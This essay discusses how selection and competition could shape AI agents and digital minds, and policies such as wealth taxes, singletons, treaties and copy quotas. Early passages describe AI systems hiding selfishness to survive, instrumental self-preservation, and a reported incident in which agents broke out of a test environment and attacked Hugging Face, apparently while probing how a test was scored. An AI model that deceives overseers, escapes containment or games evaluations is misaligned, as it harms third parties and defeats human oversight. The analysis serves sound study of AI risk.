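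This is true of a model whose behaviour has no influence on later versions. It is less clearly true if a company trains the next model on conversations that users liked, or keeps whichever version sells best. Successful deception could then affect which parameters the company keeps, and this kind of feedback is what gives a moth's genes a stake. Harris's result on deception also depends on such feedback, although his programs need no desire to deceive. Whether an AI system has a stake in Boudry's sense therefore depends partly on its developer's business practices.

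Boudry and Friederich consider a more capable agent that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness to survive. They object that this explanation is circular, because the agent must already be selfish to want to survive. For selection to explain the selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

The circularity is a problem for an evolutionary explanation of deception, but not for other explanations. Self-preservation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, because an agent can't finish a task after someone switches it off. Boudry and Friederich mention this argument, known as instrumental convergence, but set it aside as outside the scope of their article. If the argument is right, ordinary training could produce an agent that hides its intentions, and selection could then spread such agents.

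Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also challenges instrumental convergence. He traces values to living things' need to keep rebuilding themselves. Animals that ate poisonous berries left fewer descendants, so animals evolved a dislike of bitter tastes. He calls such a mechanism a "vicarious selector", because it rejects a dangerous action before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Language models don't have to maintain themselves. They produce text for people and take their goals from prompts, so in his view they have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

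He expects language models to absorb human values as well as knowledge from human writing. He also argues that no physical computer could work out the consequences of every possible action, so a machine pursuing one fixed goal could not function in the real world without such values to focus its search. The practical problem is then to make models apply the ethical values they have learned.

Heylighen's account explains why living things have drives, but it doesn't show that replicators need drives to evolve. Spiegelman's RNA lost most of its length without wanting anything. Agents that pursue assigned tasks can also cause harm without an inner drive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay described the incident as functional self-preservation. METR, an organisation that evaluates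 AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. On that reading, the attack required neither a history of natural selection nor a desire to survive.

### Who decides what is copied in late 2026

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests checking five things before deciding whether a system can evolve: whether it can copy itself or create new instances, whether its changes persist, how variants arise, what selects among them, and what access it has to computers and institutions. Deployed agents already have several of these properties. Developers and users vary their prompts, memories and tools, the changes can persist, and benchmarks and sales influence which versions survive. Many agents can also use browsers and other software.

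People still mostly control copying. Developers decide which models to release, customers decide how much use to pay for, and operators can withdraw a version. Software may start temporary instances on its own, as when one system calls dozens of models to handle parts of a task. But an instance that ends with the task leaves no descendants unless the system saves something from it, such as a revised prompt or a useful tool. Rana and Singh cite an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run, so humans no longer need to write every inherited change.

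AI systems also do a growing share of the work of designing their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures, and people supervised the work. Leading a research task involves much less than designing a whole successor, and the figures don't measure who decides which model to train or release.

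The present arrangement thus partly resembles Harris's model, in which programs design their successors while humans decide how many resources each one gets. AI is taking over the creation of variants faster than the selection among them. However, if people approve designs they can no longer evaluate, the AI's own reports may largely determine the outcome, even though people still formally make the decision.

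Boudry and Friederich expect that even autonomous AI systems would direct their own evolution. They ask why a superintelligence would submit to a blind process when it could plan its own improvement. A single system in charge might not. But if several systems compete, each may design its successors with great foresight and still be unable to choose which lineage wins, just as companies today plan their own products without controlling the market. Selection can therefore act among lineages even when each is intelligently designed. Such design protects what people value only if the designers value it too and can keep it without losing to competitors.

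## Changing what selection favours

Bostrom sees two ways to keep eudaemonic agents from losing to their competitors. One is to prevent fitness-maximizing agents from arising, which he thinks can play only a supporting role. The other is to change the fitness function, meaning the way an agent's traits and surroundings determine how fast it multiplies. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already affect this function, so a society could adjust them until eudaemonic agents were the fittest type in at least some niche. Fitness here means how fast a type's wealth grows, except when discussing copies.

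### Taxing one type to support another

The crudest method would be to ban uploads from outsourcing their mental functions to rented modules. Bostrom considers a ban expensive, because modules might be the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. If the tax were 10% of a job's cost, an upload would still rent a module that saved 30%, but it would do the work itself if the module saved only 5%.

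He would also leave many niches alone. People benefit from other species that pose no threat to them, and eudaemonic agents could benefit in the same way from unconscious agents that do useful work. The policy has to restrain only agents that would reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

A simple version taxes wealth directly. Suppose that fitness-maximizing agents' wealth grows 5% a year and eudaemonic agents' wealth grows 3%, because they spend more of it on living well. With no intervention, a eudaemonic share of one half falls to 1% in about 230 years. Now let x be the eudaemonic share of all wealth, and let the government tax the other agents' wealth at a yearly rate τ and give the proceeds to eudaemonic agents. The fitness-maximizers then grow at 5% − τ. They own (1 − x)/x dollars for every eudaemonic dollar, so eudaemonic wealth grows at 3% + τ(1 − x)/x. The two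 rates are equal when

τ = 0.02x

Holding the eudaemonic share at one half requires a tax of 1% a year, and both types then grow at 4%. Holding it at one tenth requires a tax of only 0.2%, and both grow at 4.8%. The smaller share needs a lower tax because there are nine taxed dollars for every subsidized one.

The government would not need to keep adjusting the rate. With a fixed tax, the share changes according to

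dx/dt = (1 − x)(τ − 0.02x)

which has the same form as the earlier equation for play that keeps reappearing. At a tax of 0.2%, the eudaemonic share settles at a tenth from any starting share above zero. The transfer matters as much as the tax. If the government spent the money on something that helped neither type grow, it would need a tax of 2% to stop the decline, whatever the share.

Deciding who qualifies for the subsidy would be harder. In the half-share example, a fitness-maximizing agent that posed as eudaemonic would escape the tax and collect the subsidy, so it would grow at 6% a year while genuine eudaemonic agents grew at 4%. If such impostors began with 1% of the subsidized wealth, they would own half of it after about 230 years. To exclude them, the government would have to inspect how agents live. If it wanted to protect consciousness, it would also need a reliable theory of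 which agents are conscious.

### Why markets might not be enough

Bostrom considers the objection that people who value eudaemonic lives can pay for them without a subsidy. Governments see no special need to tax investment to get people to enjoy themselves now, and an agent could invest first and spend later. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that markets would solve the problem.

Property rights may be imperfect. Powerful fitness-maximizers could seize eudaemonic agents' wealth in a coup, take it in many small raids, or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they take because they are less productive. In the half-share example, if eudaemonic agents lost a net 0.5% of their wealth to fitness-maximizers each year, the necessary tax would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

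Eudaemonic agents' values may also change, or their successors may not share them, with the same effect on the tax. If 0.5% of eudaemonic wealth came under the control of fitness-maximizers each year in this way, the government would again need a tax of 1.5%.

The remaining reason is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic agents still exist in the distant future, and a conservation fund of $10 million would achieve this. They would all be better off if each gave $10. But if one person's $10 raises the chance of success by only one in a million, the benefit to that person is worth a hundredth of a cent. Everyone might therefore spend the money on something else, and the eudaemonic type would disappear even though nobody wanted it to.

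A compulsory tax solves the free-rider problem but offers less protection against theft and lobbying. Fitness-maximizers who can influence legislation have a reason to push for its repeal.

### Selection between powers

A government can tax only the agents within its reach. Bostrom argues that if a local power supports eudaemonic agents in a way that lowers its total productivity, selection will re-emerge between powers. Rivals that care only about economic growth will outperform it, and it will eventually have to abandon the policy or become insignificant.

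The earlier numbers give an estimate of how long this might take. The tax destroys no wealth, but a power in which eudaemonic agents own half the wealth grows at only 4%, because they spend more and invest less. Suppose a rival starts with 1% of total wealth, imposes no tax, and contains only fitness-maximizers, so it grows at 5%. Its wealth matches the first power's after ln(99) divided by the difference in growth rates.

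| Eudaemonic share | Yearly tax | The power's growth | Years until the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, under a ban | None | 3% | 230 |
| 50% | 1% | 4% | 460 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 4.98% | 23,000 |

These periods would be much shorter in the fast digital economy described in Hanson's Overcoming Bias post on cultural drift. At 5% growth, an economy doubles in about 14 years. If it doubled every three months instead, and all the other rates rose in proportion, the 460 years would become about eight and the 2,300 about 41.

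The policy might also collapse long before the rival caught up. Bostrom points out that powers expecting to fall behind might cut back on eudaemonic activities in advance.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats the spread of farming as an early case of competition between communities overriding what people would have chosen. Farmers could feed more people from a given area than hunter-gatherers, and their larger populations tended to win fights over land. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, but over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

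### The case for a singleton

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to penalize its policies. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively controls major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

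A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine that rarely interferes in daily life. It could also be a moral code whose followers favour each other. If enough agents followed the code and could detect cheating, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

Governing distant colonies would be difficult because a message might take thousands of years to arrive. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require them to pass on this desire. The checks on each new generation would become stricter as technology improved. If the chance of failure stayed at one in a million per generation, a line of colonies would have a 37% chance of remaining loyal for a million generations. If the chance started at one in a million and halved with each generation, the total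 risk would never exceed two in a million.

### Where the argument weakens

The case for a singleton is weaker when the protected share is small, as the table shows. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise where humans keep 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that gain far more well-being from each unit. They think this could be at least 90% as good for ordinary humans as keeping everything, because a civilization of digital minds would be so rich. If the same growth rates applied, protecting this share would take a tax of 0.0002% a year, and the rival would need about 2.3 million years to catch up. A small reserve might therefore survive without a singleton, but it would not satisfy Bostrom's wish for eudaemonic agents to control as many resources as possible.

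Growth may also end before the rival gains a large share of wealth. If growth ended after 200 years and everyone then kept what they owned, the rival would have about 7% of total wealth in the half-share case and 1.5% in the one-tenth case. The argument applies again if resources keep changing hands after growth ends.

Finally, a power that can easily defend itself may not need to keep up with its rivals. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life partly because farming peoples lacked the ships to reach them. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that none can affect another. But easy defence protects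 only what a power already holds, so faster-growing rivals could still take most of the unclaimed territory.

Assadi calls it an "evolutionary future" when competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He argues that a world government, strong coordination between many powers or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, assuming the others are absent, must therefore put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, setting aside extinction and takeover by uncontrolled AI. For that minimum to fall below 1%, each condition would need a chance of about 79%. Assadi does not recommend particular figures. A world government would make it possible to prevent an evolutionary future,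 but it might choose not to restrain competition.

### Treaties between rivals

Strong coordination would let several powers protect eudaemonic agents without merging. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. The fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside authority to enforce the system.

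Rival powers could similarly all agree to tax fitness-maximizers, but each would gain by cheating. Assadi discusses a proposal that treaty members deposit money in advance and lose it if they break the rules. If a member of the half-share treaty secretly replaced its eudaemonic agents with fitness-maximizers, grew at 5% instead of 4%, and went unnoticed for ten years, it would be about 10.5% richer than if it had complied. A deposit worth less than that gain would not deter it. The treaty would also need inspectors who could tell the two types of agent apart, and a holder of the deposits whom no member could rob or bribe.

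More speculatively, rivals could together build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without further orders. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that appeared to verify whether an object was a nuclear weapon but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a weapon, so a country could have claimed to dismantle weapons that it had kept. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

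### Surviving through alliances

Bostrom's exception for agents that can form alliances doesn't require a singleton to exist first. Unlike plants and animals, these agents can bargain, and a general war over resources probably wouldn't divide them neatly into eudaemonic and fitness-maximizing sides. The less efficient type might therefore survive, although ecology suggests it would die out in such a war.

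Suppose two mixed coalitions each have 48% of the military power, an unaffiliated eudaemonic group has 4%, and the stronger side always wins. Both coalitions need the group to win, so it can demand a large share of the spoils. It would have much less bargaining power if one coalition already had 60%.

The winner would normally have a reason to break its promises after the war, so Bostrom's exception depends on permanent commitments. Agents might make these commitments verifiable by scanning minds and controlling their motives.

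Such a war could fail in several ways. A doomsday weapon might kill everyone, eudaemonic agents might join the losing side, and some might survive only by permanently suppressing the inclinations that made them eudaemonic. Even if the war succeeded, every side would have spent resources on weapons and lost chances to cooperate. The winning coalition would also be a singleton of sorts, and it would still have to regulate its own members so that competition among them didn't overturn the agreement. Bostrom therefore considers the war a wasteful way to reach a result that agents could achieve more directly by forming a singleton first.

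### What a singleton could cost

If a singleton turns out badly, so does the whole civilization. Suppose each government has a one in ten chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. With ten independent governments instead of one, the average share of the world under tyranny would still be 10%, but the chance of tyranny everywhere would fall from one in ten to one in ten billion.

Competition also helps to correct mistakes. When one country stagnates, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to more successful neighbours. A singleton has no neighbours, and Bostrom writes in *The Future of Humanity* that new surveillance and law-enforcement technologies might make it immune to revolt. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could even become more stable by stagnating, because "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow.

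Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, considers a slower kind of failure, the decay of global governance. Large software systems tend to decay because each change makes their parts more dependent on one another, so later changes become harder, and eventually programmers replace the whole system. Legal codes become more rigid in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries with many diverse firms seem to keep innovating, while those with very few innovate much less. Hanson doesn't claim to know which of these global governance resembles, and he asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

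Bostrom replies to some of these worries by noting that a singleton could be minimal and could deliberately maintain a variety of societies. This variety would give reformers examples, but it would also bring back some competition, and the singleton would have to stop that competition from eliminating the agents it was meant to protect. A minimal singleton may also be hard to combine with a tax that depends on how each agent lives.

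Better government might not solve the problem. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson hopes that futarchy, his proposal to choose policies with the help of betting markets, could correct cultural drift, and he can't think of a more promising remedy. But he concedes that most societies might use it for other purposes. Weak governments may have left room for the competition that kept cultures adaptive, so more effective ones could let a society pursue harmful goals faster.

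Creating a singleton by force could itself cause a disaster, especially if its opponents were powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* discusses whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government. If one country led the project, others might threaten war or withhold chipmaking components to gain access to the system. A consortium of governments would face fewer potential adversaries and could include the whole chip supply chain, but its members would still have to prevent any one of them from taking control of the system for itself.

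### Limits on copies and votes

A society could also regulate copying directly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that lets humans turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect that human societies would then restrict reproduction, and argue that similar restrictions could be fair to digital minds who can multiply that quickly.

Regulators could require founders to post a bond that covers each new mind's needs. In the earlier example of the uploaded lawyer, a computer cost $10,000, and power, space and a small personal allowance came to $4,000 a year. At a 5% return, a bond of $80,000 would cover those yearly costs indefinitely. Before wages fell, the lawyer would need about eleven months to save for each new copy instead of 38 days, and fourteen doublings would take about 13 years instead of a year and a half. The bond would slow copying without stopping it, and would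 favour lineages good at accumulating money, whether or not they were eudaemonic. Regulators would also have to find unregistered copies and prevent founders from taking the bond back.

Another option is to give every agent the same quota of copies on the same schedule, and to bar agents from buying each other's quotas. How much an agent wanted copies would then no longer affect how many it had. But a lineage could still gain by running faster, since one copy at ten times the speed can do the work of ten. Regulators would therefore have to monitor computing power as well as the number of copies.

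Copying also affects elections. If a thousand eudaemonic agents each have one vote, a single opponent that doubles daily can outvote them after ten days and repeal the tax that protects them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an agent who makes copies might have to share its vote with them, so that an original and its 999 copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. Election officials would need reliable records of who was copied from whom. They would also have to decide whether a copy that has lived separately for fifty years should still have only a thousandth of a vote.

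Welfare payments raise the same issue. A government that pays a million people $20,000 a year spends $20 billion. If four million digital minds joined the programme and the budget stayed the same, everyone would get $4,000, which might support an upload but not a human. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this would require limits on digital reproduction, unequal treatment of humans and digital minds, or both.

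### Minds that support the rules

Humans might soon be too few and too slow to enforce any of these rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that a large majority of digital minds have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. Human programmers would have to verify these motives in the first generation, and the minds would have to verify them in every later one.

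Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the worry that it is wrong to engineer someone's consent. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to respect existing institutions. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind may have no natural starting point, so its programmers have to choose some set of preferences. They also think a well-designed mind might support human rights and privileges without inner conflict. This reply fits engineered agents better than uploads, because an upload begins with a particular person's motives.

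Hanson warns against effectively enslaving digital minds through strong human control of their values. Such control would prolong cultural drift and could end in a revolt that turns out badly for biological humans.

This objection is stronger against direct control of what digital minds believe and want than against a small wealth tax, which would leave them free to form their own cultures.
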